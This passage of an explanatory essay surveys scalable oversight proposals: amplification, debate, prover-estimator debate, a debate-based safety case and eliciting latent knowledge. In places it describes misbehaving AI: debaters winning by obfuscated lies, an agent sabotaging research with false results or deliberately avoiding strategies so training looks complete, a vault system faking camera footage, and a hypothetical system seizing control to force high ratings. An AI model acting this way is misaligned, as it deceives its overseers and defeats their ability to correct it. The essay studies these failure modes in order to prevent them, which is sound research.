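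The definition also has a technical gap. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that the equation M = Amp(M) probably has many solutions, some of them strange. For example, if H answers a question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply, any reply satisfies the equation. This can't happen if every question eventually breaks into pieces that H answers alone, because those answers determine all the others. Requiring each sub-question to be easier than the question it came from would help.

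No real model can match HCH on every question. Harth's example is chess, which HCH could play perfectly. The person at the top asks a copy about each legal move, each copy asks others about each reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. With 30 legal moves in each position and 80 moves in a game, this means examining about 10¹¹⁸ games. A model trained to imitate HCH has limited time to choose its move, so it can match HCH only where a shortcut leads to the same answer.

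A model that imitates HCH imperfectly at chess only loses games, but one that answers questions about drug safety might learn HCH's confident tone without the checking behind it. Hubinger's test doesn't account for this because it assumes perfect training, which for HCH means unlimited data, time and model size. The imitative objective could therefore pass the test even if the best model anyone could train on it gave dangerous answers.

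### Whether hard questions come apart

The scheme depends on what Ought, a research organisation, called factored cognition. The hypothesis is that people can split any hard question into easier ones whose answers determine the answer to the original, and can keep splitting until someone who knows nothing about the larger question could answer each piece in, say, 15 minutes.

Suppose A₈ can answer very hard questions and H wants to answer an even harder one. If that question doesn't split into subquestions that A₈ can handle, H and A₈ together do no better than A₈ alone, so A₉ learns nothing new. The same happens if a good split exists but H can't find it, though she can ask the model for suggestions. The objective might still be aligned, but progress would stop and a rival system trained in another way could overtake this one, so the procedure would not be scalable in the full sense. Debate,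 in which two models argue before a judge, follows a single path that the models choose through the same tree of subquestions.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the work doesn't have to be split efficiently. If ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one, the next model still has something better to imitate. Organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, and copies trained only to answer the question in front of them wouldn't have conflicting interests. The copies could also work one after another on problems that people can't easily divide among a team.

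But ability grows over repeated rounds only if help from copies adds more than imitation loses. Suppose we can measure ability as a single number, and help from copies raises it by 10 per cent. If imitation then loses 5 per cent, each round multiplies ability by 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and after 50 rounds it is nine times as high. If imitation loses 10 per cent, each round multiplies ability by 0.99, and after 50 rounds it has fallen by about 40 per cent.

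Some skills, such as the flashes of insight Hubinger mentions, may not divide into smaller tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) add that a model may have good reasons it can't put into words, such as a statistical pattern in a huge dataset. For example, a model might recognise a disease from a pattern in a million scans that no doctor could describe. Training it to imitate a tree of doctors would then penalise it for making a correct diagnosis where the doctors made a wrong one.

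People divide many kinds of work in factories and markets. But amplification needs a way to divide nearly every important problem, including its sub-problems, and a single piece that nobody can split or solve may block the rest of the work.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose each person in the tree splits her question into ten, with three levels below the top. The tree then has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people, each answering one question. If each has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake, independently of the others, the chance that nobody makes one is 0.99¹¹¹¹, or about 1 in 70,000.

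The final answer can still be right when some of the replies are wrong. A bad estimate for one bus route may hardly affect the comparison of two transit systems, and the person who combines the replies may notice that two of them contradict each other. But a single false step can invalidate a long proof.

The tree can use voting to reduce errors. If three copies answer each question independently and the majority answer goes to the person above, a node fails only when at least two of them are wrong:

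3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance of an error-free tree rises to about 72 per cent, for three times as many answers.

This works only if the copies make different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same parameters and learned from the same person, so they are likely to share some blind spots. Suppose that on one question in a thousand every copy gives the same wrong answer, and that on the rest each copy errs independently 0.9 per cent of the time. The error rate of a single copy is still about 1 per cent, but voting now helps much less:

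| Answers at each node | Error-free trees if all errors are independent | Error-free trees if a tenth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 3 | 72% | 25% |
| 5 | 99% | 33% |

More votes can't raise the last figure much, because voting removes only independent errors. It increases the error rate on questions that most copies get wrong. If each copy is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time.

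In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of his copies could probably outvote the one with the urge, so the group might go wrong only once in a billion days. He treats situations that make copies fail together as a separate problem. There, how hard dangerous inputs are to find matters more than how often they occur in ordinary use, because a capable system may search for them.

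A persuasive wrong answer is an input of this kind. An argument that deceives H will probably deceive every copy of H who checks it, so all three vote the same way. Such arguments may rarely arise by chance, but they become more common if people in the tree pass on whatever convinces them, or if training rewards the model for convincing them.

Voting can be very effective. According to *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a personal research note, a system called MAKER used votes among language-model samples to complete a million steps without an error. Even a 50 per cent chance of doing that requires each step to fail less than once in 1.4 million attempts. But according to the note, independence between checks is the main constraint when language models do the checking.

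### Experiments on algorithms

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five artificial tasks. In one, the model gets a list of 64 items, each pointing to an item in the list, and must work out where it would end up after following, for example, 40 pointers. This question can be split into finding where the first 20 pointers lead and then where another 20 lead from there. Another task was to find the shortest route through a network.

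A short program replaced H. It split the questions by fixed rules and could look up single facts, such as where one item points. It returned a question mark when the replies it received were inconsistent or inconclusive. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers.

Amplification solved all five tasks. It took at most modestly more training steps than direct training and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed no correct answers, where direct training needed tens of millions, and it called the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. If the same held for real work, people could train a model by showing it how to split questions, which would take far fewer examples than showing it how to solve them.

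The model was always slightly less accurate than the pair it imitated. The pair was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was at the level below, because the pair needed several correct replies at once. These losses were small enough for the scheme to work, but the tasks had exact answers and known ways to split them. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real problems.

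In preliminary experiments, the research group EleutherAI found that the language model GPT-3 could do arithmetic tasks it otherwise couldn't when they were broken into smaller tasks. People already know how to divide arithmetic tasks this way.

### Experiments with people

From September to November 2018, Goldhaber and Evans, with help from Ought, had 103 programmers solve mathematical programming problems in relay. Each programmer worked for ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone new. The problems would have taken one programmer 20 to 90 minutes.

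The players started 40 problems and solved four. One chain reached 41 players but probably failed because of a single wrong line of code, which nobody found in ten minutes. A participant recalled that reading the problem and the earlier notes sometimes took a whole turn. He made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

These results are weak evidence against factored cognition. The players were new to the method, and 15 of the 40 problems had chains of five people or fewer. The 48 hours of work average only 72 minutes per problem, so many chains may have stopped too soon. The players also worked in a line, whereas amplification uses a tree. But the 41-player failure shows how a small error can survive when nobody has time to understand the whole.

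A later experiment by Ought (2020) was closer to the tree. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, each backed by quotations, and a second expert added quotations against them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed on the judges' combined estimates.

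The analysis used 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. Ought had to choose how to combine the judges' estimates and how high to set the pass mark. It chose these settings after seeing the results, separately for each type of argument, to accept as many true claims as possible while at least 80 per cent of accepted claims were true:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
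|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotations | 42% | 91% | 69% |

Other settings reduced the accuracy of the full trees to as little as 55 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim. Ought also says the results don't show whether the full trees were significantly better than quotations alone.

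With the best setting for the full trees, one judge who gave a step less than about a 23 per cent chance of being valid was usually enough to reject the whole claim. A majority vote would have done little good because judges tended to believe what they read, and their average estimates were mostly above 50 per cent even for false claims.

Under another setting, Ought examined nine false claims that had passed. In eight cases, the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but he wanted people to see its artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because she could answer only with quotations, so she had no way to say that evidence was missing.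 Ought proposed letting experts explain their objections, which would remove this source of shared error.

Evans announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Wei Dai, a commenter there, considered them not very conclusive and could find no later update. The experiment shows that people who each see only part of a short argument can sometimes catch a false claim. Amplification depends on a deeper tree being more reliable, which the experiment doesn't show.

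### Recursive reward modelling

In 2018, Jan Leike and others proposed a close variant called recursive reward modelling. As Shah and colleagues describe it, developers first use human feedback to train helper agents on simpler problems, then use those helpers on harder ones, and repeat. For the transit system, one helper might check cost estimates and another might forecast passenger numbers. A person uses both helpers to score a new agent's designs, and training rewards the agent for high scores. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is deciding which simpler problems to train the helpers on.

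The agent could find a design that neither the person nor her helpers would have thought of. But the objective is still a judge's approval, so the agent gains from any of the judge's mistakes that it can predict and the helpers don't correct. The questions are harder in the next round, so the helpers have to improve at least as fast as the mistakes become harder to find.

This affects Christiano's scheme too. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would use the human and her assistants to define a reward, which a new model would then maximise. For that version to be aligned, HCH must be aligned and must also remain a reliable judge when the model is searching for HCH's mistakes.

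### Amplified oversight

Google DeepMind uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods of this kind, including debate. Shah and colleagues aim for a person's feedback on an output of a superhuman system to be as good as the feedback she could give if she understood all the system's reasons for that output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. HCH is one way to picture unlimited reflection, but understanding all the system's reasons requires more than reflection, because a tree of people might never discover a pattern that the system learned from its data, however long they thought.

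Shah and colleagues use amplified oversight to address flawed training signals and treat bad generalisation to new situations separately. A practical procedure that achieved the aim of amplified oversight would therefore be a strong candidate counterexample to Harth's claim. But the definition only describes a good signal, and DeepMind presents its methods for producing one as a research agenda with many open problems.

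One of those problems is that people may have systematic biases even about simple questions. If so, splitting a hard question into simple ones would carry the biases into the final answer. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling the biases and correcting for them. To do that, developers must decide which of a person's judgements are mistakes and which express her values, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that developers can't decide this from behaviour alone.

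The simplest form of help is a model that criticises another model's work. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. A lawyer would need a very long time to check it, but could quickly judge a few lines that a second model had marked as faulty. They report that people caught more bugs in model-written code with help from models trained to find them. They also warn that people may come to accept whatever a persuasive assistant tells them, in which case the human judgement adds nothing.

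Research on related methods continues. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on training models with rewards they give themselves, cites both Christiano and colleagues and LADDER, a 2025 method in which language models improve themselves by recursively breaking down problems. But a scheme without H has nobody to supply the value judgements that Christiano wanted the model to learn.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Whether any company does so depends on what counts as a protocol, since companies already train models on the judgements of other models. According to the paper, there is also no known research on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would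 produce.

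## Debate: a judge who hears two opposing models

In amplification, a person has to ask the right sub-questions and notice when the replies are wrong. Debate gives this work to a second model and rewards it for exposing the first model's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), having found the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

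### The game

A debate has five steps:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which model said the most useful true things.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

Suppose the judge asks where she should go on holiday. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither model predicts that another statement would change her mind. The models argue only about points that could decide the result, so she never hears about the beaches in Bali or the summers in Alaska.

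Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a model that lies will lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, so both models do best by telling the truth. Because a debater's score depends on its opponent, Hubinger's test has to use a Nash equilibrium instead of an optimum. This is a pair of strategies in which neither model can do better by changing only its own. The objective passes the test if the models are honest and otherwise safe in every equilibrium.

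Under ordinary approval, the judge who had false beliefs about 8 of 100 questions rewarded a model for answering those 8 falsely. In a debate, an opponent can argue for the true answers. If the opponent can change her mind about 6 of them, lying loses on those but still wins on the other 2. Irving and colleagues worry about such cases because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggest using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly.

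Harth worried about the cost of needing a human in every round. To avoid this, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. After training, users could take a model's first answer without running a debate.

### What an opponent adds

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to work out how much an opponent could widen the range of problems a judge can decide. They modeled the judge as a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, and they let the debaters compute anything.

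| Who helps the judge | What the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Questions it can work out itself, such as whether a column of figures adds up | P |
| One adviser | Questions where a "yes" has a proof it can check, such as whether 500 exams fit a timetable without clashes | NP |
| Two opponents | Questions that require an answer to every objection, such as which player can force a win in a game of limited length | PSPACE |

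The adviser can prove that a timetable exists by producing one. If it produces none, the judge can't tell whether none exists. An opponent helps because it can challenge a claim that no single piece of evidence could prove. With two statements, the first debater wins if

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts x.

Longer debates add more replies to replies. PSPACE contains every problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it took longer than the age of the universe. Most researchers believe this class is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

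A beginner can score a finished game of Go, so two perfect players can show her who wins from a given position by playing it out. Irving and colleagues call their results analogies because they don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They wanted to show that the judge need not limit what the system can do.

### An argument of 1,024 steps

Suppose a model claims that a company's bank balance is $90,000 after 1,024 transactions, and its opponent, the critic, says this is wrong. The first model must then state the balance after transaction 512. If the critic accepts that figure, the mistake must be in the second half, and if not, it must be in the first. They divide the chosen half in the same way, leaving 256 transactions, then 128, and so on down to one. After ten rounds they agree on the balance before one transaction and disagree on the balance after it, so the judge has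 to check only a single sum.

An honest model can't lose this debate, because every balance it states is correct. If a model states a false total, at least one of the sums behind it must be false, and the critic can win by tracing the error to that sum. This would take only twenty rounds for a million transactions.

The judge has very little to read even in harder cases. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, considered computations made of simple logical operations. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other points to a mistake. For s operations, the judge needs to read at most

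log₂ s + 3

bits, or yes-or-no facts. That is 13 bits for 1,024 operations and about 23 for a million.

But the critic has to identify which half contains the mistake. In the bank balance example, it can do all 1,024 sums itself. No real machine could carry out a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and both the PSPACE result and the result about reading time assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

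### Flaws that neither model can find

Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) tested debate with human judges and human debaters, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning helped them. The new rules allowed cross-examination, in which the opponent questioned a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued and so could not adapt its answer.

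They found no rule that stopped one tactic. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a few false steps, without knowing which steps were false. Its opponent knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the false steps either. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without learning something about the factors. They don't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust it. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

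Now suppose a model uses 1,024 claims to argue that a bridge design is safe, and exactly one claim is false. The critic knows that similar bridges have collapsed but has no idea which claim is wrong. At each halving it has to guess, so its chance of reaching the false claim is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

The dishonest model wins the other 1,023 times. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, lying scores about 0.998 on average, while a perfectly honest argument scores 1. To favour honesty, training would have to be sensitive to a difference of 0.002, and a lie would be caught only about once in a thousand debates.

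The judge can't solve this with a default rule for long arguments. If she trusts them unless the critic finds a flaw, a dishonest debater can win by lying. If she distrusts them, she rejects true arguments that look the same. Barnes and Christiano examined two honest physics arguments that each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater on individual claims, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, and they thought that much confidence was probably unreasonable.

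This undermines the claim that honesty wins under optimal play, at least for debaters anyone could build. A critic with unlimited computing power would examine every claim and find the false one. A real critic can't do this, however well it is trained, so its opponent's best available strategy may be dishonest. The debate objective could therefore pass Hubinger's test if we count every imaginable model but fail if we count only models that can run on real computers. The test restricted to those models matters more for a procedure people intend to use.

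Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power. They thought many important decisions had no argument short or robust enough to verify this way, and that amplification might have the same limit. Hubinger describes a version of debate in which the models can also inspect each other's internal workings and show the judge what they find. This might reveal that a model doesn't believe its own conclusion, even if nobody can find the false step in its argument.

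### Writing the whole argument down

One repair is to make the first model write out a complete argument that a careful person could check from beginning to end. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side can then win with a realistic amount of computing power, even against a liar with an unlimited amount. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have limited work to do.

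In the simplest version, human judgements are fixed and the argument has T steps. The critic reads all of it and points to a false step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater's work grows as T log T, which is about 10,000 operations for 1,024 steps, ignoring constants. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

People often disagree, so a second theorem treats human judgement as partly random. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes one study as clearly flawed. It must state the probability that a person would agree, say 75 per cent. If the critic objects, a group of people judge the study, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 per cent. The theorem shows that a correct claim wins at least three debates in five and a false one at most two in five. Repeating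 the debate and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable.

The number of human judgements now grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in people's judgements affect the final answer. If people accept a conclusion only when they accept all 1,024 steps, and the chance of accepting each step falls by 0.0001, the chance of accepting the conclusion falls by about 0.1, so K is about 1,000. The method saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 32 here.

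Even a constant number of judgements can be large. In the published protocol, people judge a disputed step

192 × (150K)² × log 100

times, which is about 20 million when K is 1. A practical version might need far fewer, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. But the theorem alone doesn't show that the procedure would be affordable.

Its assumptions are plausible for some important tasks. A lawyer with enough time could check every clause of a long contract, so it is reasonable to require a model to justify each one. The assumptions are less plausible for Harth's long-term economic decisions, which may depend on patterns that no model can turn into a complete argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that those judgements are correct on average. They leave open what happens when people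 are consistently wrong about some questions.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

A later revision of debate still follows a short path through a long argument but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues introduced this method, prover-estimator debate, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover divides its claim into sub-claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a sub-claim to divide further and states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.

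The prover earns points by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In each round, the estimator's probability for a claim is compared with the probabilities it gives to the parts of that claim, and in the last round, with a human judgement.

In the bridge argument, the estimator is sure that one of the 1,024 claims is false but doesn't know which. It says that each half has a 1/2 chance of containing the false claim, each quarter a 1/4 chance, and so on. By the end, it gives the remaining claim a 1,023/1,024 chance of being true. If the prover bets that this is too low, it gains 1/1,024 when the claim is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is false. Its average gain is

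(1,023/1,024 × 1/1,024) − (1/1,024 × 1,023/1,024) = 0.

The prover gains nothing from hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

The main theorem needs two assumptions to guarantee that honesty earns a reward. An honest prover must know the correct answer to every sub-claim that could come up. Its argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole:

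chance of error in the conclusion ≤ ρ × largest chance of error in any part.

If both assumptions hold, an honest prover earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument divides. Even if they don't, an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep the average reward for lying close to zero. In any equilibrium where the estimator responds to the prover's strategy, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided each assumption fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions.

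For a chain of claims that must all be true, the guarantee is weak. If each half has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the whole may have a 2 per cent chance, so ρ is 2. With ten halvings, the minimum reward for honesty is 1/2,048, which is no better than the 1/1,024 advantage honesty had when the critic guessed. To guarantee that 95 per cent of answers are correct, each assumption must hold on all but about one question in 205,000.

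The method works better when several pieces of evidence support a conclusion. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies find this. Two of the 8 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If two of them, chosen at random, are always wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of error and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. The theorem improves on guessing when ρ is well below the number of sub-claims, which is 12 here. But in the proof, the computation the estimator needs grows as 2^(3q) for q sub-claims. For 12 sub-claims, that factor alone is about 69 billion.

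If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the estimator can defeat them by giving low probabilities to many sub-claims. The system then rejects true answers as well as false ones. This is safer than accepting lies but makes the system less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical sub-claims to a proof-checking program and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain observations.

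The proof also doesn't provide a way to train the estimator. It constructs one by a procedure that needs the true answers at every stage, so nobody could run it on the questions for which people want debate. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but ordinary training may not find it. A revision dated July 2026 corrects the theorem, because an earlier version had defined stability incorrectly.

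### Experiments

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that could see only four or six pixels. Two debaters, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. In the stricter version, the liar had to name its digit at the start, and the honest debater got credit for an image only if it could beat all nine possible lies.

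| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change digit | Honest wins, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater had an advantage, especially when the liar couldn't change its answer. But the debaters could only choose which true pixels to reveal, so they couldn't invent evidence, and a question with ten possible answers leaves little room for an obfuscated argument.

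Later experiments used language. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that several groups, including Khan and colleagues (2024), found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked. Others, including Kenton and colleagues (2024), did not find the same general benefit when this advantage was small or absent. Most of the experiments used questions about long passages, with short debates that barely broke the argument into parts. When only the debaters can read the passage, they can settle a dispute by quoting it, but a model whose only advantage is better reasoning may have no comparable evidence to quote.

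In 2025, researchers compared debate with three other oversight games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to estimate how often one player will beat another, to measure the gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had the highest success rate for the same gap, but that every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

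*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate in a setting closer to training, where a weak judge sees a problem and a stronger model's answer and decides whether to reward the answer. Debate worked better than hearing one adviser or seeing the answer alone, which is encouraging because these rewards would form the training objective.

Other trials suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adjusts for what judges believed before each debate, so that knowledge they already had isn't counted as a benefit of debate. Human judges improved, but most of the weaker AI judges did not improve as much. In one comparison without that adjustment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent. The rise was statistically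 significant (p = 0.044), but the fall was not (p = 0.068). These results are a reason for caution about replacing human judges with models to save money.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement together. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 per cent for the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent for stronger ones. A weak judge may find an agreed conclusion easier to check than two clever arguments. But rewarding models for agreement during training could teach them to agree on something false, which is why Irving and colleagues wanted one model to gain only when the other lost.

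A judge may also respond to how a model presents its evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives debaters a fixed set of facts, a fixed conclusion and separate instructions about style, so the style of an argument can change while its evidence stays the same. If judges' verdicts change with the style, training will reward persuasive wording as well as truth.

### A safety case based on debate

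Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case for debate, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They tried to include everything a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research by reporting false results. The agent works in an isolated datacentre for about 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

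The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training during use keeps its error rate low.
4. Errors at that rate are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, an average of 5 are bad, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions in one run. If the errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in a run is less than one in a million. But an agent that took 20 bad actions in one run out of four and none in the others would have the same average. Buhl and colleagues therefore rely on retraining the agent during use and on preventing it from coordinating across runs.

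They consider the first claim a major gap. A model might deliberately avoid trying strategies that training would reinforce, such as giving a good counterargument that it is hiding from people. Training could then appear complete without having reached the equilibrium. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Ordinary training might also fail to find the equilibrium even if the model isn't deliberately avoiding it.

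The second claim requires people to judge the final sub-claims without consistent biases, which won't average out during training as random mistakes do. It also requires the truth to have an argument that people can follow, but an experienced researcher may recognise a promising experiment without being able to explain why it is promising. A false conclusion might survive if a debater uses a word in different senses in different sub-claims. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which can expose this trick.

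Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they limit it to research questions that don't involve value judgements and settings where a few mistakes can't do much damage. A completed version could support using AI systems for some safety research. It would not show that debate can train a system to make economic decisions for a country, where people may disagree about what counts as a good result and a single mistake could do great damage. Even for research, they leave open how far training a model to answer honestly would make it act as people want.

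## Training a model to report what it knows

Amplification and debate are both meant to turn what a model has learned into steps that a person can check. The judge's job would be easier if she could ask the model whether a plan would do harm and rely on its answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in December 2021, describes the problem of training a model to answer such questions honestly. Latent knowledge here means information that a model uses to make its predictions but that doesn't appear in its output.

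### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It can operate many devices there, but people can see inside only through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, receives the video so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People score some of these predicted videos, and the developers train a model to predict the scores. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted video scores best.

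Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. Suppose one plan stops a thief, while another lets him take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both predicted videos show the diamond on its pedestal, so both plans get the highest rating. But to predict the video after the theft, the predictor has to account for the picture blocking the camera's view. Its internal state therefore records that the diamond is gone, although the video still shows it.

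Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than the system can fool, even though more cameras would catch more tricks. They propose adding a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. If the reporter truthfully answered that the diamond was no longer in the room, people could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

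### Two reporters with the same score

To train the reporter, developers need questions with known answers. They could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does and notice clumsy tampering. They would label those cases and hope that the reporter also answers honestly when the plans become too complicated for people to understand.

At least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score in this training:

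- The direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's calculations and puts them into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at any point inside the vault.
- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
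|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | Present | Gone | Present |

The two reporters give different answers only in cases like the last one, which people can't label correctly. If people leave these cases out of the training data, both reporters get a perfect score. If they label even a few of them "present", the translator's correct answers are marked wrong and the simulator, which reproduces the mistakes, scores higher, just as the pleasing model beat the honest one.

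This problem involves both outer and inner misalignment. If the objective is to match people's labels on every question, the simulator scores best, so the objective fails Hubinger's test. If the objective covers only easy questions, it also fails, because both reporters are optimal. Training could then produce either one, depending on how the model generalises, as in the maze with the red doors. To pass, an objective would have to do more than compare answers with human labels.

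Christiano and colleagues thought that solving this problem could lead to an objective that is safe to maximise. They imagine a system that becomes extremely intelligent by learning to bake cakes, which people score from 1 to 10. It then takes over the world and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10. To avoid this, developers would search for the knowledge that would let people with AI assistance bake cakes as good as the system's. They would work out how that knowledge relates to plain facts, such as whether people are alive, and have the assisted people score predicted futures by whether humans stay safe and free to make their own decisions later. Finally, they would train a new system on those scores. Christiano and colleagues saw possible problems at every stage but thought that eliciting the knowledge was much of the difficulty, so a solution would provide a large part of a counterexample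 to Harth's claim.

### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC's method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. If the builder can't show that the situation is inconsistent or that the strategy would work there, the builder has to propose a new strategy. The breaker's counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, its answer is plainly false, and its predictions rely on the truth.

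Christiano and colleagues simplify the game by assuming that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of possible facts in which the probability of each depends on others. They think a good strategy should at least work in this simple case, though they don't expect real models to be this tidy.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator uses number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator knows what happened and can label the case correctly, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets the case wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate an observer who checks all 100. It would get the operator's cases right and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

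AI assistants could teach people more physics. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that debate or amplification can train honest assistants. The operator could then label and train on attacks that no unaided person would understand. Their counterexample is that gradient descent may discover things with less compute than any process that also explains them. For example, training a system to explain why proteins fold might take much more compute than training one only to predict their shapes. With a realistic amount of compute, the predictor could then know things that the assistants can't teach. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person available would still match every label.

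If people skip the explanations and adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. A person using it could predict what the camera will show but couldn't say whether anyone had stolen anything. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

The other proposals consider how a reporter reaches its answers as well as what it answers. Training would minimise

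errors on labelled questions + λ × penalty,

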